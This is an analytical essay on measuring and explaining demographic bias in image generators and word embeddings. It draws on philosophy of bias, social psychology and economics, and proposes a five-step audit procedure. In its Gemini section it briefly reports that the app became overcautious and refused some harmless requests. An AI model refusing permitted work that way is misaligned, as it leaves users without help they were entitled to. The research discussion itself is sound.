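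The pictures may be less ambiguous than they look. The two Qwen models guessed "female" for 37% and 42% of pilots but only 12% of hairdressers, a pattern that matches neither the workforce nor any familiar stereotype, so something in the drawings probably influenced the answers. Clothing colour can have such an effect, since giving construction workers a pink hat roughly halved the male lean inside Qwen2-VL. If Gemini tends to draw men, it may have given its faceless hairdressers a masculine build, and this may have affected the models' answers even though the one human checker didn't notice it. Real photographs produced similar answers, but the researchers tried them only for construction workers and nurses, so the most surprising results still come only from generated pictures.

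### When rare names look like prejudice

A test designed to measure attitudes can end up measuring frequency. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used 1.12 billion Twitter posts to train a separate word embedding for each of 214 American metropolitan areas. They then tested whether names common among Black Americans lay closer to unpleasant words than names common among White Americans did. The resulting scores correlated with all five of their measures of racial hostility, including average IAT scores (0.23) and residential segregation (−0.19).

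Only two of the five correlations were in the expected direction. Areas whose posts seemed more anti-Black showed more bias on the IAT and in direct questions, but less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. Once van Loon and colleagues accounted for how often Black names appeared in each area's posts, none of the five correlations was statistically significant.

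Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and word embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore lands closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about those who have it. Black names are rarer where fewer Black people live, so the test was partly an indirect measure of how many Black people lived in each place.

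The adjustment does not prove that the posts were free of prejudice. If prejudice makes people mention their Black neighbours less, removing the effect of name frequency also removes some of the effect of prejudice. For segregation, the coefficient was −0.12 with the usual social and economic controls and still −0.12 with the control for names, although it was no longer significant.

Several of the results above could share this flaw because they depend on distances between embeddings. Frowning Black women scored low on both good and bad traits, which looks more like an effect of unfamiliar pictures than of an attitude. The link between Black faces and unpleasant words could also come partly from rarity, but rarity alone would also move Asian faces toward unpleasant words, and they were closer to pleasant ones. In GPT-2, the link between men and age held after Guilbeault and colleagues controlled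 for word frequency. Embedding distances play no part in the ages that people assigned to photographs, in ChatGPT's résumés, or in the models' direct guesses about hidden faces.

The result most open to challenge is Wolfe and Caliskan's comparison of American states, in which the Black share of BLIP's results correlated with White residents' bias, even after controlling for the Black share of each state's population. In the Twitter study, correlations with both bias measures also remained significant after controlling for population share. They disappeared only when the control was the frequency of Black names in the posts. The equivalent check for BLIP would be to count how often captions naming each state accompany pictures of Black people in its training data.

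## Whether a statistically accurate output can still be biased

Women make up 87.3% of American nurses. If an image generator drew women in 87.3% of its pictures of nurses, many people would call it unbiased because its pictures would match the profession. Martin (2016) admits in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?* that stereotypes often lead people to assume things that are untrue and unfair, but argues that applying one can be rational when it is generally true. On this view, anyone who ignores an accurate base rate will be wrong more often.

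Other people judge a set of pictures by whether it shows each group equally. By Seshadri and colleagues' even-split definition, the same generator would be off by 37.3 percentage points. Someone who prefers that definition can still accept the workforce figure. They may worry that pictures affect who people think can do a job, and the experiment in which image searches strengthened people's gender associations partly supports that worry.

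Another objection is that people deserve to be treated as individuals, whatever the statistics about their group. The philosopher Lawrence Blum considers the failure to see someone as an individual a fault in all stereotyping. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) calls this objection "disarmingly slippery" and considers four things it could mean. One is that people rely on false generalisations about groups. If that were the whole objection, it would not apply to accurate generalisations.

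### Bias as departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), describes bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". According to Kishore's 2024 review of the book, Kelly means genuine norms, such as the norm against racial discrimination, not mere conventions or statistical averages. Calling a generator "biased" is therefore uninformative unless the speaker names the norm. The imaginary generator meets a norm of accuracy about the US workforce but departs from a norm of equal representation.

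The right norm can also depend on someone's role. Public Discourse (2023) gives Kelly's example of a woman who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. The right norm for pictures similarly depends on how they are used. A set of pictures of nurses in which 87% are women would suit a report on today's workforce but might be a poor choice for a campaign to recruit men.

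Sometimes a person can't meet one norm without departing from another. Kelly discusses several ways to describe such cases, including a relativist view, on which the same conduct can be biased relative to one norm and unbiased relative to another. The relativist view suits audits of image generators well, since two auditors can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the output is biased.

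Kelly also separates biased processes from biased outcomes. Public Discourse illustrates this with a pollster who interviews people in only one small city that happens to match the whole country. The result is accurate, but the method is bad and would probably fail elsewhere. The same is true of a generator whose caption skew and shrinkage cancel out.

Philosophers disagree about whether accuracy is a genuine norm. A review of Thomas Kelly's *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that the norm is to fit beliefs to the evidence, and that someone with misleading evidence can be wrong without being biased. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often photographs captioned "engineer" show men, and those photographs overstate men's share of the profession. The model is biased on Kelly's account because it departs systematically from the truth about engineers. The reviewer would locate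 any bias in the photographs, since the model has followed its evidence.

The reviewer also imagines a referee who always calls one kind of foul by the wrong name, whichever team commits it. The errors are systematic, yet the referee seems incompetent rather than biased. Shrinkage is similar because it makes predictable errors but applies the same rule to every group.

Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) compares Kelly's account with a rival, functional account that Johnson helped develop. On the functional account, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open, and it can be good or bad. For example, people interpret what they see as if light comes from above, which it usually does. The prompt "a nurse" leaves gender open, and a generator that draws a recognisable person has to settle it somehow, so every such generator is biased in this neutral sense. Kelly's *In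 Defense of Bias* (2025) replies that many typical cases of bias don't involve open questions of this kind. An auditor doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because both accounts require a norm to determine which skews are objectionable.

Johnson gives the example of an admissions officer who looks only at test scores and never learns an applicant's gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, Johnson argues, the decisions can still be biased by gender. By the same reasoning, accurate pictures of a workforce could perpetuate the discrimination that shaped it. A defender of accuracy would answer that the injustice is in the labour market and the pictures only reflect it. That answer is stronger for a chart of the workforce than for a model that helps choose whom to hire.

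### Who is the doctor?

In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) tested what people do when accuracy and equal treatment conflict. They told 574 visitors to the Project Implicit website about Jonathan and Elizabeth, one of whom was a doctor and the other a nurse. Under the base rate principle, Jonathan is more likely to be the doctor, while under the fairness principle the two are equally likely to be.

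Suppose 60% of doctors are men and 87.3% of nurses are women. If someone picks a doctor and a nurse at random and gets one man and one woman, the odds that the man is the doctor are (0.60 × 0.873) to (0.40 × 0.127), or about 10 to 1. Answering "equally likely" ignores these base rates and is much less statistically accurate.

Most volunteers gave that answer anyway. On a scale from −3 (Jonathan is definitely the doctor) to 3 (Elizabeth definitely is), the average was −0.30. But on an IAT that paired the two names with the two jobs, the same people clearly linked Jonathan with "doctor", with an average D of −0.43.

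Cao and Banaji then told some volunteers that Jonathan was the doctor, some that Elizabeth was, and the rest only where the two had gone on holiday. Once someone knows who the doctor is, neither principle should matter. In both groups that were told who the doctor was, stated answers moved almost to the correct end of the scale, but the IAT scores did not. The table gives average D scores for this experiment and two variations, one of which used the invented names Lapper (a man) and Affina (a woman). A negative score means a stronger association between the man and the first job.

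| Names and jobs | Volunteers | Before the facts | Told the man has the first job | Told the woman has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan, Elizabeth: doctor, nurse | 574 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.20 |
| Richard, Jennifer: scientist, artist | 808 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.05 |
| Lapper, Affina: doctor, nurse | 659 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.16 |

In a fourth experiment, with 1,417 volunteers, both people were men, Matthew and Benjamin, one a scientist and the other an artist. The scores began close to zero and ended on the correct side whichever man was the scientist. Cao and Banaji conclude that gender stereotypes caused the earlier failures.

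The abstract describes implicit beliefs as "immune" to facts that contradict a stereotype, which is too strong. Scores usually move towards zero when people retake the test, and in the first experiment they moved to −0.30 among volunteers who learned only about holidays. Compared with that group, learning that Jonathan was the doctor moved the average by 0.13, and learning that Elizabeth was the doctor moved it by 0.10 the other way. The two effects were similar in size, but the average started too far from zero for the second to bring it past zero.

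The scores also don't show that volunteers were using real base rates. A D score isn't a probability, and Cao and Banaji don't treat it as one. Women are nearly half of American scientists in official figures, so the link between Richard and "scientist" may reflect a stereotype more than the makeup of the workforce. The stated answers are easier to interpret. When asked about two particular people, most volunteers preferred treating them equally to choosing the more probable answer.

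### When an accurate figure misleads

*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) argues that a belief in an accurate statistic about a group can still be flawed. People who believe a statistic usually make an unstated assumption about how projectable it is, meaning which new cases it can safely be extended to. That assumption can be wrong even when the statistic is accurate.

Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* uses Dalmatians to show how an accurate statistic can mislead. Suppose most Dalmatians in Britain are infertile. Someone who learns this might tell a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed, since it is probably infertile already. But the dogs are infertile because their owners had them spayed, so the statistic is not evidence that an unspayed Dalmatian is infertile. Similarly, a statistic about the share of American nurses who are women is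 accurate for American nurses today, but it may not hold in another country or after a campaign to recruit men.

Emerick and Hildebrand add in *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* that nobody is justified in projecting a social statistic onto new cases without some explanation of why it holds. Social patterns depend on customs that change, unlike the expansion of heated copper, which happens under a wide range of conditions. Pictures can also help keep a statistic true, for example when pictures of nurses as women put men off nursing.

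The obvious reply to Munton is that the mistake lies in projecting the 87.3% figure beyond present-day American nurses. Someone who applies it only to them makes no mistake, so Munton's argument shows that people can misuse accurate figures, not that the figures themselves are biased. Picinali (2025), in *Some critical thoughts*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot. In Puddifoot's example, someone concludes from high arrest rates among Black people that a Black acquaintance is more likely to use drugs. Puddifoot takes this to show that a stereotype reflecting reality can lead to worse judgments, which Picinali denies. The example can indeed be read as an ordinary inaccuracy, in which a true belief about arrests has turned into a false one about drug use.

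I think this reply succeeds against the claim that accurate figures are biased in themselves, but it gives less protection to image generators.

Unlike a workforce table, a generated picture of a nurse isn't labelled with a country and year, so viewers can apply it to any place or time. A model trained on one period's photographs will also keep generating pictures of nurses based on them for years afterwards.

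Munton has since argued that people sometimes have good reason to neglect base rates. Munton (2023), in *Lost in (Modal) Space*, holds that fitting beliefs closely to the evidence helps people learn how the world is but can stop them from learning how it could be. Munton (2021), in *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, uses the example of children's books. A story with many male nurses would misrepresent the workforce while teaching children that men can be nurses. The argument depends on people learning what is possible mainly from experience, and it supports unrepresentative pictures only where viewers don't take them for a record of the facts.

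### Gemini and the executive order

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini app found that it drew people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms, among other historical errors. Google paused the app's generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained the failure in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The app had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

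Raghavan still aimed to show a range of people, but he distinguished prompts that leave a person's identity open from those that settle it by naming a group or a historical setting. Cao and Banaji's volunteers made the same distinction when they treated Jonathan and Elizabeth as equally likely to be the doctor until they learned which one was.

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites an unnamed major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order attributes this to putting diversity requirements ahead of accuracy, and directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

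It is clear what an accurate picture of the Founding Fathers would show, and Google and the order agree on it. It is not clear for "a nurse", because the prompt names no country or year and asks for one picture, which can't be 87.3% female. Whoever sets the default for such prompts has to choose a norm, even if they use the American workforce.

### Tests that score both norms

Huang and colleagues (2025) built *Fact-or-Fair* in response to the Gemini pictures. They used 19 official statistics about social groups to write objective questions, which test whether a model's answers match the statistics, and subjective questions, which draw on common errors in human judgment to test whether the model wrongly applies group patterns to individuals. Of the six language models and four image generators they tested, GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 did comparatively well. The paper also proves that its measures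 of factuality and fairness trade off against each other.

No generator can draw nurses as both 87.3% women and 50% women, so accuracy and equal representation conflict for a single prompt. Testing them with separate questions avoids some of this conflict, because a model can output the correct percentage without using gender to guess one person's job. But the fairness score counts applying a base rate to an individual as a mistake, and Martin disputes that it is one.

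*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang et al., 2025) tests whether language models treat groups differently when they should. For example, the United States requires men but not women to register for military service, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong. The benchmark has about 16,000 questions and separates those based on facts from those based on values. Across ten models, common methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognizing when groups should be treated differently, which is the error Gemini made with historical figures. The study did not test image generators.

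### Ten pictures of a nurse

Suppose ten people each ask a generator for one picture of a nurse. All ten get a woman if it always shows the most likely gender, and about nine do if it samples at the workforce rate. The table adds a third policy, an even split, and shows how often a picture under each policy would match the gender of a real American nurse picked at random.

| Policy | Average number of women in ten pictures | Chance that a picture matches a random nurse |
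|---|---|---|
| Always draw the likeliest case | 10 | 87.3% |
| Sample at the workforce rate | 8.7 | 77.8% |
| Draw women and men equally often | 5 | 50% |

The 77.8% is the chance that both are women (0.873²) plus the chance that both are men (0.127²). Always drawing a woman is the most accurate policy for each picture, at 87.3%, but it leaves out men, who are about one in eight nurses. Sampling represents the profession as a whole accurately but gives each user a worse guess. Only the even split meets the norm of equal representation, and it is the least accurate both for each picture and for the profession as a whole.

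Fairness to individuals is no basis for choosing between the three, because the prompt isn't about a particular nurse. It would matter if a user uploaded a photograph of a man in scrubs and asked whether he was a nurse or a doctor. A model that answered "doctor" because of his gender would be treating him differently from a woman in the same clothes, even if the guess was statistically sound.

Even with all ten pictures, an auditor might not be able to tell which policy the generator followed, since sampling at the workforce rate would produce ten women about 26% of the time. The auditor would need 23 pictures, all of women, for the chance of getting that result by sampling to fall below 5%.

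## A procedure for separating the explanations

Economists have the same difficulty when they study discrimination by employers. One employer may reject women because he dislikes hiring them, and another because he believes, perhaps wrongly, that they are less productive on average. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) showed that dislike and mistaken beliefs can lead to exactly the same decisions.

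In an example that fits their model, two employers, Smith and Jones, each add 80% of an applicant's test score to 20% of the average productivity they expect of the applicant's group. Both expect men to average 5 and hire any man whose total is at least 6, so a man needs a test score of 6.25. Smith requires the same total from women but thinks they average 3. Jones thinks women average 5 but requires a total of 6.4 from them. A woman therefore needs a test score of 6.75 with either employer. Suppose women really average 4.5. A researcher who assumed that both employers knew this would conclude that each requires a total of 6.3 from women, which would overstate Smith's dislike of women, which is zero, and understate Jones's.

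We could tell the employers apart by asking them what they believe, or by giving them more test scores for each applicant, because the group average would then matter less. With ten scores per applicant, Smith would require an average score only 0.05 higher from women than from men, while Jones would require one 0.41 higher.

Bohren and colleagues also ran an online hiring experiment. They had 589 people answer 50 maths questions, then asked 577 others, acting as employers, what they would pay to hire people from this group. Each correct answer was worth one cent to the employer. The employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than American ones, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. They believed that the Indian workers had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, which more than accounts for the extra pay. Without data on these beliefs, comparing pay with performance would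 suggest a dislike of Americans. After the researchers told the employers the true averages, the extra pay halved. Bohren and colleagues also reviewed 105 economics papers on discrimination and found that only seven tested for mistaken beliefs.

A mismatch between a model's output and the census can rule out faithful copying of the population, but it can't show whether exaggerated frequencies, attitudes or the pipeline caused it. Comparing employees' pay with their performance has a similar limit in studies of employers. A model has no dislikes apart from what it has learned, and asking it about its beliefs is not a reliable way to find out what it learned. But researchers can count the pictures and captions a model learned from, change them and train it again, which they can't do with employers.

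Extra evidence can also help separate the explanations for a model's bias. If BLIP labels Asian people as not American only because the photograph contains no evidence besides their faces, adding a US passport should nearly close the gap with White people. But Bohren and colleagues warn that the method needs more evidence of the same kind, because an employer may trust a degree, for example, more for one group than for another. BLIP might likewise give a passport less weight next to an Asian face, so a remaining gap would not show where the association came from.

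### Five steps

1. Name the reference class and the probability in question, such as the share of women among engineers employed in the United States in 2023.
2. Collect six baselines for the same list of words. Four are a group's share of the population, of online images, of the training images, and of the training images whose captions leave the group unstated. The others are people's estimates of the share and a measure of their attitudes.
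3. Choose words for which the baselines disagree, and write down what each explanation predicts before producing any output.
4. Measure the output and see which baseline comes closest, in level as well as in correlation.
5. Change one part of the pipeline at a time (the sampling settings, the training images or the captions) and measure again.

People's estimates of frequency and their attitudes need separate questions. *StereoTales* (2026) asks raters whether an association is frequent in real-world data and, separately, whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, and its instructions explain that both can be true. The frequency question allows only "yes", "no" and "I don't know", so a study of occupations would have to ask for a percentage instead. The harm question doesn't measure attitudes toward the group, which would require a rating scale or an IAT.

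The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the whole story.

| Step | Frequency | Attitude | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the reference class | One population fits all groups | No single population fits all groups | People in training images fit better than any real population |
| 2. Collect baselines | Training images match the population | Images or captions depart from the population in line with attitudes | Gaps appear at particular stages, whatever people's attitudes |
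| 3. Choose a case, such as social workers | About 82% women | The share that fits people's idea of a social worker | The share in images with unmarked captions |
| 4. Compare predictors across cases | Population shares predict best | Attitude measures predict best | Shares in unmarked captions predict best |
| 5. Change the sampling settings | Little change | Little change | Skew changes |
| 5. Rebalance the images only | Output moves to the new shares | Some skew remains | Output moves, but captions still skew it |
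| 5. Edit the captions only | Little change | Skew falls | Skew falls |

The attitude and pipeline explanations predict the same result for edited captions, because attitudes can reach a model only through its pictures and words. An experiment on caption writers could separate them. Researchers would ask people to caption photographs that differ only in the face, and record who writes "female engineer". If writers mention a woman's gender because women engineers are rare, how often they do so should vary with their estimates of the share of engineers who are women. If they mention it because women engineers seem out of place to them, it should vary with their attitude scores. If they mention it to provide searchable keywords, it should vary with the instructions.

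### When the baselines move together

A regression of the output on several baselines often can't separate their effects. If two predictors have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. If census shares and people's beliefs are correlated at 0.9, the variance is about 5.3 times as large, and the margin of error, which grows with the square root of the variance, is about 2.3 times as wide. A researcher would then need about 263 occupations to get the precision that 50 would give with uncorrelated predictors.

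Adding more occupations would not fix errors in the baselines. Suppose true workforce shares fully determine a generator's output, and people's beliefs correlate with those shares at 0.9 but have no effect of their own. If a fifth of the variation in recorded census shares is error, perhaps because official categories fit the prompt words badly, a regression on both beliefs and census shares would produce standardised coefficients of 0.51 for beliefs and 0.48 for census shares. Beliefs would appear to matter slightly more than workforce shares, the only real cause. Such errors could have contributed to Garg and colleagues' finding that stereotype ratings displaced workforce shares as a predictor.

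Choosing cases where the baselines disagree reduces the first problem. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the variance is only 1.3 times what it would be with unrelated predictors. But this choice can make the second problem worse, because some disagreements, perhaps including the one over "scientist", come from a bad match between word and category, so researchers should check the categories before they choose the cases.

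### Engineers, from the workforce to the picture

Engineers are one of the few cases with figures for most of the stages. The workforce figure comes from Gupta and Brown, and the rest come from *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*.

| Engineers | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| US workforce, 2023 | 16 |
| LAION images with "engineer" in the caption | 25 |
| Those whose captions state a gender | 40 |
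| Those whose captions leave gender unstated | 10 |
| Stable Diffusion's pictures | 10 |

The generator seems to exaggerate a real imbalance somewhat if the baseline is the workforce, and to cut women's share by more than half if the baseline is all the training images. But its pictures match the training images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender, so the skew was already present in those images.

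These shares also determine how often captions state each gender. Women appear in 40% of the images whose captions state a gender and 10% of the rest, so about half the captions must state one for the overall share to be 25%. Of 100 images, 25 show women, and 20 of those have captions that say so. The other 75 show men, and 30 of those have captions that say so. Captions therefore state gender for about 80% of the women and 40% of the men. Women's share rises from 16% in the workforce to 25% in the captioned images, then falls to 10% among images whose captions don't state a gender. Generation adds no visible change, so the six-point gap between the workforce and the generated pictures is the net result of these two larger shifts.

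This evidence favours the pipeline explanation for engineers, but it leaves open why people mark women more often. Across the 62 occupations in the study, captions mentioned a woman's gender less often where women were more common in the images (a correlation of −0.46). Rarity predicts marking, which is consistent with the frequency explanation, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Attitudes could account for some of the rest, but nobody has yet compared marking rates with attitude scores for the same occupations.

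The comparison is approximate because the figures come from different years and samples. A caption may also refer to a sound engineer, whom the official engineering category excludes. Seshadri and colleagues sampled 500 captions per occupation, so the 10% for unmarked captions comes from at most 250 images. It could be off by about four points, enough for a small amount of amplification to go unnoticed.

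Gupta and Brown found that only 3% to 4% of generated engineers were women, using different prompts and versions of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace's tendency to mistake women for men could explain part of the difference.

### Retraining on altered data

We can forecast the effect of retraining from the marking rates for engineers. The table shows the share of women among images with unmarked captions. A generator that copied those images exactly would draw the same share of women.

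| | Captions as people wrote them | Captions state gender equally often for women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Images as collected (25% women) | 10% | 25% |
| Images rebalanced (50% women) | 25% | 50% |

Rebalancing the images alone would raise women's share to 25%, as would evening out the captions alone. Only doing both would raise it to 50%. A researcher who changed only the images would still find a male majority and might wrongly conclude that the data were not responsible for it.

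In the largest experiment of this kind, *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP-style models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some on the original data. For others, they balanced the numbers of men and women and removed the correlation between gender and occupation, in both pictures and text. They then measured each model's general lean towards "man" or "woman" on pictures unrelated to gender, and how much more strongly it linked occupations with one gender than with the other.

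Balanced data reduced both the general lean and the links between gender and occupation, which is direct evidence that training data cause part of the skew. The general lean depended mostly on the data used last, even if balanced data made up only the final 10% of training. The occupational links changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, whether it came first or last. Briefly fine-tuning a finished model on balanced data could therefore leave most of an occupational link in place, even if the original data had created it.

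The models may also have learned to link occupations with gender indirectly. A model might associate pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and other pictures show machines with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried removing the correlation between gender and such proxies, including computers and briefcases. This reduced the models' overall lean toward one gender but left stronger links between gender and occupation than simple balancing did, probably because the algorithm could not meet so many conditions at once.

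The experiment can't separate frequency from attitude, because balancing removes a skew whatever caused it. The experiment also changed pictures and text together. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) has the same limitation. The researchers edited photographs to change a person's gender, changed any gendered words in the captions to match, and fine-tuned a CLIP model on the results. In the edited pairs, women and men appear equally often and captions state their gender equally often, so the effect of who is pictured can't be separated from the effect of stating gender in the caption.

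Earlier findings on fine-tuning also conflict. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites one study that found no effect of pretraining bias on later tasks, and another that found an effect only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. In a third study, on text models, changing the bias in the fine-tuning data affected only models without pretraining.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made the four-way comparison in the table, but several have changed or tracked one part of the process. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on faces that were 58% female. Deeper networks trained on the same data generated an even larger share of women, so a model's design can add skew by itself. These generators took no prompts, so captions did not contribute to the skew.

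*i1* (2026), the closest work to the caption experiment, trained an open text-to-image model on the same images with different sets of machine-written captions. It compared picture quality and did not measure bias, but the same method would work with captions that differ only in whose identity they mention.

The most detailed study of training stages used a text-only model, OLMo 3, whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations. The first version had been trained only on general text. After training on example answers, the odds that a worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the first version. After two further stages, they were 2.77 and then 3.14 times as high. If half of the workers had been women at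 first, 76% would have been women after the last stage.

The example answers can't easily explain the shift. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations they mentioned men more often. However, the first version could not follow instructions, so it received a different kind of prompt, which may account for some of the initial jump. The later versions shared a prompt, and the increases between them were much smaller. The study compared existing versions rather than retraining the model on altered data, so it shows when the skew changed but not which examples changed it.

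Stable Diffusion takes its text embeddings from CLIP, so retraining it on new captions would leave any skew in CLIP untouched. Guidance can also undo rebalancing. Kim and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 lean towards women when the prompt is blank, and that guidance turns this into a stronger male skew for occupations. Suppose a generator draws men in 60% of its images of engineers without extra guidance. By the idealised formula, a guidance scale of 3 raises this to 77% if a blank prompt gives an even split, but to 93% if it gives two women for every man. Researchers should therefore test a retrained generator at several guidance scales.

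### What the steps cost

Naming the reference class and getting official workforce figures are both free. Measuring people's estimates and attitudes requires a survey, probably of several hundred people or more. Generating pictures with open models is cheap. Gupta and Brown made their 8,000 pictures on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The training-image baselines take more work. Girrbach and colleagues have labelled the people in LAION-400M and share the labels on request. But LAION distributes only links to the images, and by September 2022 about 9% of the image-text pairs were no longer available. Even with the data, it is hard to decide which captions are comparable to a prompt. Roos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring only how the skew changed with the sampling settings.

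Retraining takes by far the most computation of any step. Roos and colleagues could train a small face generator on a single professional graphics card, but repeating the work of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind would take the resources of a large laboratory. Comparing existing models, as Ghate and colleagues did with 131 versions of CLIP, takes much less computation, but those models differ in more than their data.

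Outsiders can't compare a closed model's output with its training images or retrain the model on altered pretraining data. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) notes that methods based on rebalancing or fine-tuning need access to the training data or the model's parameters. Outsiders can still compare a closed model's output with the population, online images, and people's estimates and attitudes. But they often can't change the guidance scale, and hidden prompt rewriting may affect what they measure.

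Downloading a model isn't enough to separate the explanations either. Kim and colleagues could run Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 at any guidance scale. They suspected that rebalancing during training had caused the lean towards women on blank prompts, but they could not check because neither developer has published its training data or methods.
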